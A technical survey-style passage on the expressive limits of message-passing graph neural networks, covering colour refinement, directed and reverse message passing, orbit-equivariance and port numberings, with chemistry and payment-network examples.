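*A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives a larger example from chemistry, decaprismane and dodecahedrane, which both have the formula C₂₀H₂₀. The carbon atoms of decaprismane form a ten-sided prism, and those of dodecahedrane form a dodecahedron. In both molecules, each carbon has three carbon neighbours and one hydrogen. Even with the hydrogens included, colour refinement cannot distinguish the molecules, because in both it gives all the carbons one colour and all the hydrogens another. If the two molecules belong to different classes, an MPNN must misclassify one of them, whatever its parameters.

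Non-regular graphs are affected too. Decalin and bicyclopentyl both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. The carbons of decalin form two hexagons that share an edge, and those of bicyclopentyl form two pentagons joined by an edge. Each skeleton has ten nodes and eleven edges. In each, two adjacent carbons, here called junctions, have three carbon neighbours, and the other eight have two.

The first round separates the junctions from the rest. The second separates the carbons next to a junction from those farther away. The third changes nothing, because both molecules already have the following colouring.

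| Carbon | Its carbon neighbours | Number in decalin | Number in bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| junction | one junction, two near carbons | 2 | 2 |
| near (next to a junction) | one junction, one far carbon | 4 | 4 |
| far | one near carbon, one far carbon | 4 | 4 |

The hydrogens again don't help distinguish the molecules, since each junction has one and every other carbon has two. The table does not include the lengths of the rings. In both molecules, a far carbon is next to another far carbon, and colour refinement does not record whether the path past that second carbon leads back to the same junction or to the other one.

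A simple global measurement, the number of shortest paths through each edge, does separate the molecules. Removing the edge between the junctions splits bicyclopentyl into two pentagons but leaves decalin as a single ring of ten atoms. Every path between the pentagons must use that edge, so it scores very high, and decalin has no such edge. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) describes a method for classifying molecules that uses this measurement.

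Colour refinement can still distinguish some graphs that contain rings. *Generalization limits of Graph Neural Networks in identity effects learning* (D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli, 2025) studies graphs made of two rings joined by one edge, such as the skeleton of bicyclopentyl. It proves that the two nodes on that edge, the junctions, get the same colour exactly when the rings have equal length. Each junction differs in degree from the rest of its ring, and this difference spreads along the ring by one node per round. The colours therefore depend on each node's distance from its junction, and a longer ring can have nodes at a distance that a shorter one lacks. Colour refinement can thus separate two joined pentagons from a joined square and hexagon, although both graphs have ten nodes and eleven edges. The paper also reports that some networks trained on this task succeeded, although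 generalising beyond the training set was difficult and depended on the architecture.

### Wrong labels, counts and links

When two graphs share all their colours, an MPNN makes errors at individual nodes as well as in its output for the whole graph. For a node $v$ of a directed graph, *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management* defines a label $\mathrm{Cyc}_\ell(v)$, which is 1 if $v$ lies on a directed cycle through exactly $\ell$ distinct nodes and 0 otherwise. In fraud detection, such a cycle can represent money that returns to its sender through a chain of transfers.

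Suppose the edges of the hexagon and the two triangles all point the same way round their rings. Every node then has one incoming and one outgoing edge, so an MPNN gives all twelve nodes the same output. The correct value of $\mathrm{Cyc}_3$ is 1 at the six triangle nodes and 0 at the six hexagon nodes, so the network is wrong at six nodes whether it outputs 0 or 1.

The same weakness affects counting. In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proved that MPNNs cannot count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. A copy is induced if its nodes have no edges among them beyond those in the pattern. For each pattern, they constructed two graphs that contain different numbers of induced copies but get the same output from every MPNN. This matters in chemistry because certain groups of atoms indicate how a molecule will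 behave, and chemists have long compared molecules by counting such groups.

MPNNs can count some patterns when the copies need not be induced. Chen and colleagues proved this for stars, in which one centre is joined to some number of leaves. For nodes without features, the degrees are enough, because a node of degree $d$ is the centre of $d(d-1)/2$ stars with two leaves. The hexagon and the pair of triangles each contain six such stars. All six are induced in the hexagon, but none are in the triangles, where the two leaves are always adjacent.

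Predictions about pairs of nodes can fail even inside one vertex-transitive graph. Suppose a network applies a function to the final states of two nodes to predict whether they should be linked. All nodes of the hexagon have the same state, so all 15 pairs get the same score, even though six pairs are neighbours, six are two steps apart and three are opposite each other. No automorphism carries a pair at one distance to a pair at another, so equivariance does not require these pairs to get equal scores, although it does require all six nodes to get the same colour.

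*Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer* (2022) uses decalin to illustrate the problem. Each of decalin's two rings has two carbons next to the junctions. From one such carbon, the two in the other ring are two and three bonds away. Those two lie in the same orbit, so their states are equal, and a link predictor that uses only node states cannot score the closer one higher. A better colouring of single nodes would not help, because no equivariant function of nodes can separate them. The predictor needs information about each candidate pair, such as the distance between its two carbons.

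### How common are these failures?

Colour refinement separates almost all pairs of random graphs. Babai, Erdős and Selkow studied random graphs in which each pair of nodes independently has an edge with probability 1/2. They proved that the probability that colour refinement gives every node its own colour tends to 1 as the number of nodes grows. When it does, an MPNN that matches the test can also distinguish all the nodes. Chen and colleagues remark that, judged by such results, existing networks are already close to maximally powerful, which could make stronger ones seem unnecessary. They turned to counting because it is closer to what people use the networks for.

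Anastos, Kwan and Moore (2024), in *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism*, extended the theorem to graphs that are only partly random. They start from any graph on $n$ nodes, however symmetric, and flip each pair of nodes with probability $p$, removing the edge if there is one and adding it if there is none. If $p$ is at least $(1+\varepsilon)\log n / n$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, colour refinement gives every node of the result its own colour with probability tending to 1. So on large graphs, randomly flipping a small fraction of the pairs is almost always enough to remove the failure.

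The required change is small compared with the number of pairs, but it can be large compared with the number of edges. For $n = 1000$ the threshold is about 0.0069, or roughly 3,450 flips among 499,500 pairs. A graph with 1,000 nodes of degree 3 has only 1,500 edges, so it would end up with more new edges than old ones. The theorem is therefore little reassurance for molecules, whose atoms have few bonds each. The threshold can't be lowered by much either. Anastos and colleagues describe a graph made of many separate 3-regular pieces with at most ten nodes each. If $p$ is at most $\log n/(20n)$, the flips usually leave many pieces untouched, and colour refinement cannot separate the nodes within these pieces or distinguish pieces of different shapes.

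They also studied random graphs whose nodes have a bounded average number of neighbours, which resemble molecules more closely in this respect. Colour refinement alone almost suffices to identify these graphs, and the only obstacle is connected pieces that contain exactly one cycle. Separate rings are the simplest such pieces, so the hexagon and the two triangles are an example of this failure.

None of these results measures how often failures occur in a particular dataset. In molecules, atom and bond types often break the uniformity that the examples depend on.

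### Can stronger tests recognise vertex-transitivity?

Since colour refinement gives one colour to every regular graph, it cannot recognise which of them are vertex-transitive. Fuhlbrück and colleagues asked whether the stronger tests can. The test 2-WL colours ordered pairs of nodes. It starts by recording whether the two nodes of a pair are equal, adjacent or neither, and then recolours each pair by going through every possible third node:

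$$c^{(t)}(u,v) = \{\!\!\{\big(c^{(t-1)}(u,w),\ c^{(t-1)}(w,v)\big) : w \in V\}\!\!\}.$$

The first round counts the triangles that contain each edge, which separates the hexagon from the two triangles. The colour of the pair $(u,u)$ serves as the colour of node $u$. $k$-WL colours tuples of $k$ nodes in the same way.

On a vertex-transitive graph, all pairs $(u,u)$ get the same colour, by the same induction as in the first proof. The converse fails, but for graphs with a prime number $p$ of nodes Fuhlbrück and colleagues found an exact criterion. Leave aside the graphs with all possible edges or none, which are vertex-transitive anyway. Any other graph with $p$ nodes is vertex-transitive exactly when it meets three conditions:

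- 2-WL gives all pairs $(u,u)$ the same colour.
- For some number $d$, every node is the first member of exactly $d$ pairs of each remaining colour, so there are $(p-1)/d$ such colours.
- If one marks any single node and runs 2-WL again, exactly $(p-1)/d$ colours of pairs of different nodes have $d$ pairs for each first member, and all others have one.

Their example is a ring of seven nodes with edges and non-edges exchanged. Each node has two others at each of the distances 1, 2 and 3 along the original ring, so $d = 2$ and there are three colours. Marking a node leaves only one symmetry, the reflection that fixes it. The marked node still has two indistinguishable partners at each distance, so three colours each contain two pairs starting at that node. From any other node, 2-WL can tell all partners apart.

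The whole check takes time $O(p^4 \log p)$ and requires marking a node. The Paley graph on 29 nodes is vertex-transitive and strongly regular: every node has 14 neighbours, any two adjacent nodes share 6 neighbours, and any two non-adjacent nodes share 7. Forty other graphs have the same parameters, and none of them is vertex-transitive. Without marking, 2-WL cannot distinguish any of them from the Paley graph.

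For some other numbers of nodes, $k$-WL cannot reliably tell whether a graph is vertex-transitive unless $k$ is large. Fuhlbrück and colleagues proved that for every $n$ divisible by 16 there are two graphs with $n$ nodes, one vertex-transitive and one not, that $k$-WL fails to distinguish for all $k$ up to $0.01\sqrt{n}$. They construct two connected vertex-transitive graphs $A$ and $B$ that are not isomorphic but are hard for $k$-WL to separate. Two copies of $A$ form a vertex-transitive graph because an automorphism can exchange the copies, but a copy of $A$ with a copy of $B$ does not, because no automorphism can map $A$ onto $B$. For colour refinement, a hexagon can serve as $A$ and two triangles as $B$. Two hexagons form a vertex-transitive graph and a hexagon with two triangles does not, but colour refinement gives all twelve nodes the same colour in both graphs.

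The constant 0.01 makes the bound weak for small graphs, since it rules out 2-WL only for graphs with at least 40,000 nodes. But the bound still means that no fixed $k$ works for all graphs. For every $k$ there is a graph that is not vertex-transitive even though $k$-WL gives all its nodes one colour, as colour refinement does with the Frucht graph. It remains open whether any algorithm recognises vertex-transitive graphs in polynomial time.

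### When symmetric nodes need different outputs

Some tasks require different outputs for nodes in the same orbit, which no equivariant network can provide. Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks give the example of drones that have to split up to find a target, even though their positions in the communication network are equivalent. Another example, from drug design, is modifying the anaesthetic fluroxene, which has three fluorine atoms bonded to the same carbon. Replacing one with chlorine and another with bromine raises the molecule's LogP, a measure of how readily it dissolves in fats, from 1.7 to 2.4. Any permutation of the three fluorines is an automorphism, so an equivariant network must replace all of them with the same element or leave all of them alone.

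It doesn't matter which fluorine becomes chlorine, as long as one of them does. Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks turn this into a weaker requirement than equivariance. A function $f$ is orbit-equivariant if for every graph $G$, every relabelling $\pi$ and every orbit $r$ of $G$

$$\{\!\!\{f(\pi(G), \pi(v)) : v \in r\}\!\!\} = \{\!\!\{f(G, v) : v \in r\}\!\!\}.$$

For an orbit-equivariant function, the order in which the nodes are listed may decide which node of an orbit gets which output, but it may not change the orbit's collection of outputs. Every equivariant function is orbit-equivariant, and an orbit-equivariant function is equivariant if it always gives all nodes of an orbit the same output.

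They propose two networks of this kind. Both first run an ordinary MPNN and use colour refinement to find the orbits. Orbit-Indiv then numbers the nodes within each orbit and passes each node's state and number to a final perceptron. In $m$-Orbit-Transform, the MPNN computes a default output for each orbit and up to $m-1$ exceptions, which the network then assigns to single nodes in the order they are listed.

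The guarantee depends on colour refinement finding the true orbits. On the Frucht graph, both networks would treat the twelve nodes as one orbit, so the arbitrary order in which the nodes are listed could decide the outputs of nodes that are not equivalent. Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks therefore claim orbit-equivariance only for graphs whose orbits colour refinement can distinguish.

They compared these networks with a plain GCN and with two older methods, one that gives every node a unique identifier and one that gives every node a random number. In the Bioisostere dataset, the network must decide whether to keep or replace each atom of a drug molecule to make the molecule as insoluble in fats as possible. The two Max-Orbit datasets are artificial tasks on real molecules, in which the network must give the nodes of each largest orbit a prescribed mixture of labels, with two different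 labels in one dataset and six in the other. The table shows the percentage of test graphs each network solved completely, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Bioisostere | Max-Orbit-2 | Max-Orbit-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 52.4 | 0 (by construction) | 0 (by construction) |
| GCN with unique identifiers | 66.1 | 20.0 | 66.8 |
| GCN with random numbers | 63.6 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| Orbit-Indiv | 69.9 | 51.9 | 83.4 |
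| $m$-Orbit-Transform | 57.1 | 47.9 | 10.6 |

Orbit-Indiv did best on all three datasets. On Bioisostere, its lead over unique identifiers was smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was about five points for both. The difference is clearer on the artificial tasks, but they are designed so that no equivariant network can succeed.

Symmetry explains only part of the errors on Bioisostere. Of its 961 molecules, 156 require different outputs for nodes in the same orbit, so a perfect equivariant network could solve about 84%. The plain GCN fell more than 30 percentage points short of that, and even Orbit-Indiv, which can give such nodes different outputs, fell 14 points short.

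## What does passing messages against the direction of edges add?

In many graphs, the edges have a direction. In a payment network, for example, each edge runs from the payer's account to the recipient's. A standard MPNN on such a graph sends messages only in the direction of the edges, so each node $v$ receives the states of its incoming neighbours $N_{in}(v)$ but not those of its outgoing neighbours $N_{out}(v)$. Reverse message passing adds the messages from $N_{out}(v)$. This makes the network as expressive as colour refinement that uses both directions, but no more so.

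### Counting outgoing edges

An account that has never received a payment gets an empty multiset at every layer. Its state then depends only on its own feature and the number of layers, however many accounts it has paid. Such nodes are common. In seven of the eight datasets listed in *Edge Directionality Improves Learning on Heterophilic Graphs* (Rossi, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023), between 23% and 63% of the nodes have no incoming edges.

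The failure extends to whole graphs. Suppose that in one group of four accounts, one account pays two others and the fourth neither pays nor is paid, while in a second group, the first account pays the second and the third pays the fourth. In both groups, two accounts receive nothing and two receive a single payment from an account that has received nothing, so a standard directed MPNN gives both groups the same output. Rossi and colleagues use this example with the payments reversed, because the one-way network in their comparison collects states from outgoing neighbours instead.

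Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs*, define a layer with reverse message passing by two aggregations and one update:

$$a_{in}^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{AGG}_{in}\big(\{\!\!\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N_{in}(v)\}\!\!\}\big),$$

$$a_{out}^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{AGG}_{out}\big(\{\!\!\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N_{out}(v)\}\!\!\}\big),$$

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ a_{in}^{(t)}(v),\ a_{out}^{(t)}(v)\big).$$

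One such layer is enough to compute the out-degree $d_{out}(v)$, the number of edges that leave $v$. Let every node start with the state 1 and let both aggregations be sums. Then

$$a_{out}^{(1)}(v) = \sum_{u \in N_{out}(v)} 1 = d_{out}(v),$$

and an update function that returns its third input gives $h_v^{(1)} = d_{out}(v)$. In a multigraph the sum has one term for each edge, so it counts payments and not recipients.

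Reverse messages also let a node draw on more of the graph. Without them, information reaches $v$ only from nodes that have a directed path to $v$, but reverse messages let it travel against one edge and then along another. Rossi and colleagues give the example of predicting when a paper appeared, using a network in which each paper has edges to the papers it cites. If one article cites both A and B, A's state can travel back to the article and then forward to B. Papers cited by the same article often date from about the same time, so A's features help to date B.

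### Why ignoring direction is no substitute

A simpler remedy would be to treat every edge as undirected, so that messages travel both ways and each node merges them all in one aggregation. The network can then count a node's edges but cannot tell how many are outgoing.

Suppose account x pays accounts y and z, and y pays z. Account x has two outgoing edges and no incoming ones, while z has the reverse. Ignoring edge directions leaves a triangle, which is vertex-transitive, so an undirected MPNN gives all three accounts the same state at every layer. A standard directed MPNN can already distinguish them because their in-degrees are 0, 1 and 2. Reverse message passing can fail to distinguish them if it uses the same function to aggregate in both directions and the update uses only the sum of the two results.

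Rossi and colleagues built an artificial task that needs both directions. Each of 5,000 nodes in a random graph carries a random number between −1 and 1, and the network must predict whether the mean over a node's incoming neighbours exceeds the mean over its outgoing neighbours. A version of GraphSAGE with two aggregations, one for each direction, solved the task almost perfectly, while the undirected version did no better than guessing. Versions that used one direction reached about 75%, roughly what one would expect from knowing only one of the two means. Given only the incoming mean, for example, the best guess is "yes" if it is positive and "no" if it is negative. That guess is always right when the two means have opposite signs, which happens half the time, and right about half the time otherwise.

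### Where the idea came from

Egressy and colleagues credit the idea to *edGNN* by Jaume, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), as does *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management*. But the edGNN layer separates the two directions less fully than the equations above. It sums the labels of incoming and outgoing edges separately, then puts the states of all neighbours into a single third sum, whatever the direction of the edge.

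The difference matters for a directed ring of three nodes coloured red, green and blue. In one graph the edges run from red to green to blue and back to red, and in the other they run the opposite way. In both graphs each node has one incoming edge, one outgoing edge and neighbours of the two other colours, so edGNN gives nodes of the same colour the same state in both graphs at every layer. Reverse message passing separates the graphs in one layer, because the red node's outgoing neighbour is green in the first and blue in the second. Jaume and colleagues proved that edGNN can match a directed version of colour refinement, but that version merges the neighbours' colours in the same way as edGNN.

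A closer precedent is the relational graph convolutional network, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has a separate weight matrix for each type of edge, so if one adds a reversed copy of every edge and gives the copies their own type, the network aggregates the two directions separately. Rossi and colleagues point out that their directed version of GCN is a relational network of this kind.

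The reversed copies of the edges must also be directed. Rossi and colleagues give two non-isomorphic directed graphs that become identical when two undirected edges, one of type "original" and one of type "inverse", replace each arrow. An undirected edge looks the same from both ends, so the pair does not show which end was the source.

### Does it exceed the bound?

Heeg, Sauer and colleagues (2025), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Follow the Arrow of Time*, list networks that use edge direction among the attempts to go beyond 1-WL. Whether reverse message passing succeeds depends on which version of 1-WL one compares it with. The natural version for directed graphs, which Rossi and colleagues call D-WL, keeps the two sets of neighbours apart:

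$$c^{(t)}(v) = \Big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\ \{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N_{in}(v)\}\!\!\},\ \{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N_{out}(v)\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

No network with reverse message passing can separate nodes or graphs that D-WL fails to separate. The proof uses the same induction as for ordinary MPNNs, with a second multiset of neighbours.

Conversely, as with ordinary MPNNs, the network matches D-WL if all its functions are injective. GIN's encoded sums, one for each edge direction, meet this condition under the same assumptions as before.

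The upper bound also follows from the earlier theorem. If we add a labelled reversed copy of each edge, reverse message passing becomes an ordinary MPNN on a graph with labelled edges, and the bound covers such graphs too.

So a network that also passes messages against the direction of edges can distinguish more graphs than colour refinement that uses only incoming edges, but no more than colour refinement that uses both incoming and outgoing edges. On an undirected graph, the extra messages add nothing, because each edge counts as a pair of opposite arrows and every node has the same incoming and outgoing neighbours.

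Rossi and colleagues also proved that networks with two aggregations are strictly more powerful than undirected MPNNs, but the result depends on counting a neighbour twice when it has edges in both directions. If a single undirected edge replaces the two arrows, each kind of network can separate some graphs that the other cannot. For example, one graph might have six accounts that each pay the next in a ring, and another might have three pairs of accounts that pay each other. Every account has one incoming and one outgoing edge, so D-WL gives all twelve the same colour. After the replacement, accounts in the ring have two neighbours and those in the pairs have one, so an undirected MPNN can separate the two graphs.

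Rossi and colleagues used this replacement in their experiments and expected it to make little difference, because two-way edges are generally rare. In seven of their eight datasets, at least 85% of the edges run only one way, but in the eighth only 65% do.

Later theoretical work also separates the two directions. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) defines its networks for directed graphs following Rossi and colleagues. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) matches classes of networks with fragments of logic, and notes that these results carry over to directed graphs if the network distinguishes incoming from outgoing neighbours.

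*Improving Graph Neural Networks by Learning Continuous Edge Directions* (2024) studies "fuzzy" edges, which have a weight in each direction. It proves that its network can match a weak form of the directed test, which adds up the weights of all neighbours of the same colour. This form therefore cannot distinguish two red neighbours with weights 0.5 and 0.5 from two with weights 0.2 and 0.8, but a stronger form can.

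### Directed graphs that still defeat it

Suppose that every node of a directed graph has the same feature, $p$ incoming edges and $q$ outgoing edges. In a finite graph $p$ must equal $q$, because every edge leaves one node and enters one. All nodes start with the same state. If they still share a state $h$ after $t-1$ layers, then at layer $t$ every node aggregates $p$ copies of $h$ from its incoming neighbours and $q$ copies from its outgoing neighbours, and computes

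$$\mathrm{UPD}\big(h,\ \mathrm{AGG}_{in}(\{\!\!\{h,\dots,h\}\!\!\}),\ \mathrm{AGG}_{out}(\{\!\!\{h,\dots,h\}\!\!\})\big).$$

The three inputs are the same at every node, so all nodes share a state again. The same argument applies to two graphs with the same $p$, $q$ and starting feature. Conversely, the first round of D-WL separates any two nodes that differ in in-degree or out-degree. A directed graph without features therefore keeps a single colour exactly when in-degree and out-degree are both constant across its nodes.

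The directed hexagon and the two directed triangles of the previous section all have $p = q = 1$. Suppose every node starts with state 1, and each layer adds to a node's state the state of its incoming neighbour and ten times that of its outgoing neighbour. All twelve nodes then have state 12 after one layer and 144 after two, so a sum readout gives 864 for both graphs. Reverse message passing therefore cannot determine whether money returns to its sender after three transfers or after six. *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management* proves that it also cannot distinguish two rings of length $\ell$ from one ring of length $2\ell$, for any $\ell \geq 3$.

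Constant degrees are not necessary for the failure. Return to the three accounts in which x pays y and z, and y pays z, and take two separate copies. Now rearrange the payments into a single ring of six:

$$x_1 \to y_1 \to z_1 \leftarrow x_2 \to y_2 \to z_2 \leftarrow x_1.$$

The in-degrees in both graphs are 0, 1 and 2, yet the stable colourings agree.

| Account | Incoming from | Outgoing to | Number in two triangles | Number in the ring |
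|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | none | one y, one z | 2 | 2 |
| y | one x | one z | 2 | 2 |
| z | one x, one y | none | 2 | 2 |

When an account x pays accounts y and z, an edge also connects y and z in the triangles but not in the ring. D-WL does not record this difference.

### Beyond directed colour refinement

One way to separate more graphs is to run the same procedure on a different graph. Heeg and colleagues do this for networks whose edges have timestamps. If Alice pays Bob on Monday and Bob pays Carol on Tuesday, Alice's money can reach Carol, but if Bob pays first, it cannot. Without the times, both cases are the same directed path.

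Their construction turns each payment into a node and draws an edge from one payment to another if the second starts where the first ended and follows within a set waiting time. The two payments are then adjacent in the first case but not in the second. The full construction also includes the original accounts as nodes, to record which payments share an account. Heeg and colleagues proved that their message-passing network has the same power as colour refinement on this new graph. Colour refinement still limits the network, but the new graph contains information about order that the original arrows did not.

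In *Higher-Order Topological Directionality and Directed Simplicial Neural Networks*, Lecha, Cavallo and colleagues (2024) also give states to edges and directed triangles, and pass messages among them. They prove that some of these networks separate directed graphs that D-WL cannot. They define a directed triangle as an ordered triple of nodes in which the first has edges to the second and third, and the second has an edge to the third. The accounts x, y and z form one. The two separate copies therefore contain two directed triangles and the ring of six contains none, which is enough to tell the two graphs apart.

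But three nodes whose arrows run in a circle do not form a directed triangle, since no ordering of them meets the definition. The construction therefore has only six nodes and six edges for a pair of such circles, and the same for the directed hexagon. Across both graphs, all the nodes have the same surroundings, and so do all the edges, so this network also gives the two graphs the same output.

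## What do port numbers add?

When an account receives two identical payments from senders in the same state, an MPNN cannot tell whether one sender made both. Reverse message passing doesn't help, because it adds messages from recipients without identifying which messages share a source. With port numbers, each node numbers its own neighbours, and every message carries the numbers for its edge. The network can then count distinct senders and separate some graphs that colour refinement cannot. But the numbering is usually arbitrary, and some numberings don't help the network distinguish anything more.

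### Numbering the neighbours

A port numbering of a simple graph, which has at most one edge between any two nodes, numbers the $d$ neighbours of each node $v$ from 1 to $d$ in some order. The pair $(v,i)$ is port $i$ of $v$. Every edge has two numbers, one at each end, and they may differ. We write $p(u,i) = (v,j)$ if port $i$ of $u$ leads to port $j$ of $v$. The numbering is consistent if $p(p(u,i)) = (u,i)$ for every port, so that port $j$ of $v$ leads back to port $i$ of $u$.

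Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*, introduced ports to graph neural networks. In the notation used here, their layer is

$$h_v^{(t)} = f^{(t)}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \big(h_{u_1}^{(t-1)}, q_1\big),\ \dots,\ \big(h_{u_d}^{(t-1)}, q_d\big)\Big),$$

where $u_i$ is the neighbour at port $i$ of $v$, and $q_i$ is the number that $u_i$ has given to $v$. The function $f^{(t)}$ receives a list instead of a multiset, so it can treat the first neighbour differently from the second. Their network, CPNGNN, places all the entries end to end, multiplies them by a weight matrix and applies ReLU. It assumes a maximum degree $\Delta$ and fills the unused places with a blank symbol.

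We can also keep the multiset and attach both port numbers to each state, as in $\{\!\!\{(h_{u_i}, i, q_i)\}\!\!\}$. This contains the same information because $i$ gives the order. A network with ports is therefore an MPNN on a graph with labelled edges, and the earlier bound still applies if colour refinement uses the same labels.

Even a sum can preserve the order. Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020) proved in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks* that, for suitable functions $f$ and $g$, the sum $\sum_i g(i)\, f(x_i)$ determines which state is at each port. For example, if the states are single digits, we can take $g(i) = 10^{-i}$ and $f(x) = x$. A 3 at port 1 and a 7 at port 2 then give 0.37, and swapping them gives 0.73.

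### Counting senders

In a directed multigraph, Egressy and colleagues give every edge an incoming port number at its recipient and an outgoing port number at its sender. *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management* states the rules formally:

- Parallel edges from the same sender to the same recipient share both numbers.
- Edges from different senders to the same recipient have different incoming numbers.
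- Edges from the same sender to different recipients have different outgoing numbers.

Each message carries both port numbers as edge features. Suppose an account receives three payments from Ann and two from Ben. If Ann has port 1 and Ben port 2, the five messages carry the incoming port numbers 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Adding a 1 for each message gives the number of payments, 5, and the largest incoming port number gives the number of senders, 2. The largest is still 2 if Ann and Ben swap ports. With reverse message passing, the largest outgoing port number likewise gives the number of distinct recipients.

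Without ports, even a network with reverse message passing can fail at this. For example, two databases might each contain two customer records and two phone numbers, with an edge from a record to a phone number each time the record lists it. In the first database, both records list both numbers. In the second, each record lists a different number twice, perhaps because someone imported the data twice. In both databases, every record has two outgoing edges and every phone number has two incoming ones, so directed colour refinement cannot separate them, although the records share a phone number only in the first.

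Incoming port numbers resolve this, because a phone number receives port numbers 1 and 2 in the first database and the same port number twice in the second. *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy* proves that two layers are then enough to find every record that shares an attribute with another record of the same type. The first layer counts the distinct records at each attribute, and the second sends the counts back to the records.

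Egressy and colleagues tested whether trained networks could find the nodes with more than three distinct senders in random multigraphs. They measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged nodes that are correct) and recall (the share of qualifying nodes that are flagged). GIN scored 95.6% without ports and 99.6% with them. Without ports, GIN cannot count distinct senders, but counting incoming edges works nearly as well on these graphs. About 35.2% of the nodes have more than three incoming edges and 32.4% have more than three distinct senders, so flagging every node with more than three incoming edges would give an F1 score of about 95.9%.

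Account numbers would also distinguish the senders, but a network could memorise the account numbers of known fraudsters, which would not help it with accounts it has not seen. Port numbers avoid this because they are local, so number 1 refers to a different account at each node.

### From anonymous networks to neural networks

Port numbers come from the theory of anonymous networks, in which identical computers without names exchange messages. Each computer can tell its own connections apart but does not know which computer is at the other end. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that no deterministic algorithm can find the centre of every graph if the nodes have no unique identifiers.

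Sato and colleagues connected graph neural networks with local algorithms, in which each computer must produce its output after a fixed number of rounds of messages. They compared networks that aggregate their neighbours' states as a set, as a multiset or as a list with port numbers. If the set of possible node features is finite, each class of networks solves exactly the same problems as a corresponding class of local algorithms. Known results about local algorithms imply that, with node degrees as the only features, networks using multisets are strictly stronger than those using sets, and networks using port numbers are strictly stronger than both. GIN aggregates multisets, so networks with port numbers are strictly stronger than GIN.

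A network with port numbers can select exactly one leaf of a star by choosing the leaf at port 1 of the centre. GIN cannot, because it gives every leaf the same state and so selects all of them or none. Sato and colleagues trained a two-layer CPNGNN on this task using a star with three leaves, and it succeeded in all ten trials, while GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT all failed.

Selecting a single leaf of a star is a different ability from separating non-isomorphic graphs. The leaves form one orbit, so no equivariant function can select just one. CPNGNN can because the port numbering distinguishes the leaves. The numbering is arbitrary, but that does no harm here because the task accepts any leaf as correct.

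Sources disagree about which port numbers the messages carry, and the same star shows why this matters. Egressy and colleagues write that in the original method, a node attaches only its own port numbers to the messages it receives. They point out that this would make the leaves of a star indistinguishable, since each leaf has a single port, numbered 1. To build unique node IDs from ports and an ego ID, Egressy and colleagues need the port numbers from both ends of each edge.

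Egressy and colleagues' argument about the leaves is right, but they misdescribe the original method. Sato and colleagues define a layer that includes $q_i$, the port number at the sender's end, and the position in the list gives the port number at the receiver's end. Without $q_i$, CPNGNN could not have solved the task on the star. Both methods therefore pass both port numbers, and Egressy and colleagues added the treatment of edge directions and parallel edges.

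### Numberings that change nothing

Take the hexagon and the two triangles again, and let every node give the number 1 to its clockwise neighbour and 2 to the other. Every edge then has a 1 at one end and a 2 at the other. If all nodes share a state $h$ after some layer, then at the next layer each of them computes

$$f\big(h,\ (h, 2),\ (h, 1)\big),$$

so they share a state again. All twelve nodes match at every layer, as they do without ports.

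On the directed versions of these rings, no port numbering helps, even with reverse message passing. Each node has only one incoming and one outgoing edge, so every port number is 1.

The clockwise numbering is a special case of a construction for Cayley graphs. The nodes of a Cayley graph are the elements of a group, a set with an associative multiplication in which every element has an inverse. Given a set $S$ of generators that contains the inverse of each of its members, an edge joins each node $g$ to $gs$ for every $s$ in $S$. Each node $g$ uses the name $s$ for its port to $gs$, so $gs$ uses the name $s^{-1}$ for its port back to $g$.

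For any group element $a$, the map $g \mapsto ag$ sends $gs$, the neighbour of $g$ at port $s$, to $ags$, the neighbour of $ag$ at port $s$. The map is therefore an automorphism that preserves the ports. For any two nodes $g$ and $g'$, the map with $a = g'g^{-1}$ sends $g$ to $g'$, so all nodes have the same state at every layer.

The hexagon is the Cayley graph of the numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6, with the generators $+1$ and $-1$. The generators $+2$, $-2$ and $+3$ give the triangular prism, and $+1$, $-1$ and $+3$ give $K_{3,3}$. If we number the ports in the order listed, then in both the prism and $K_{3,3}$ every edge that leaves a node by port 1 arrives at port 2 of its neighbour, and every edge that leaves by port 3 arrives at port 3. A network with ports therefore cannot tell the two graphs apart under these numberings.

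A port numbering can look the same from every node even if the graph has no symmetry. In the Frucht graph, each of the twelve nodes has two neighbours on a ring and a third across it. If each node numbers its clockwise neighbour 1, its anticlockwise neighbour 2 and the remaining one 3, every edge on the ring joins port 1 at one end to port 2 at the other, and every edge across it joins port 3 to port 3. All twelve nodes therefore have the same state.

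### Approximate solutions to hard problems

Sato and colleagues required a network to give a valid answer under every consistent numbering, so these numberings limit what it can achieve. They studied three classic problems:

- A minimum dominating set is a smallest set of nodes such that every other node has a neighbour in the set.
- A minimum vertex cover is a smallest set of nodes that touches every edge.
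- A maximum matching is a largest set of edges that share no nodes.

For the first two, an approximation ratio of 2 means that the network's set is at most twice the size of the best one, and for matching it means that the network's set is at least half the size of the best one.

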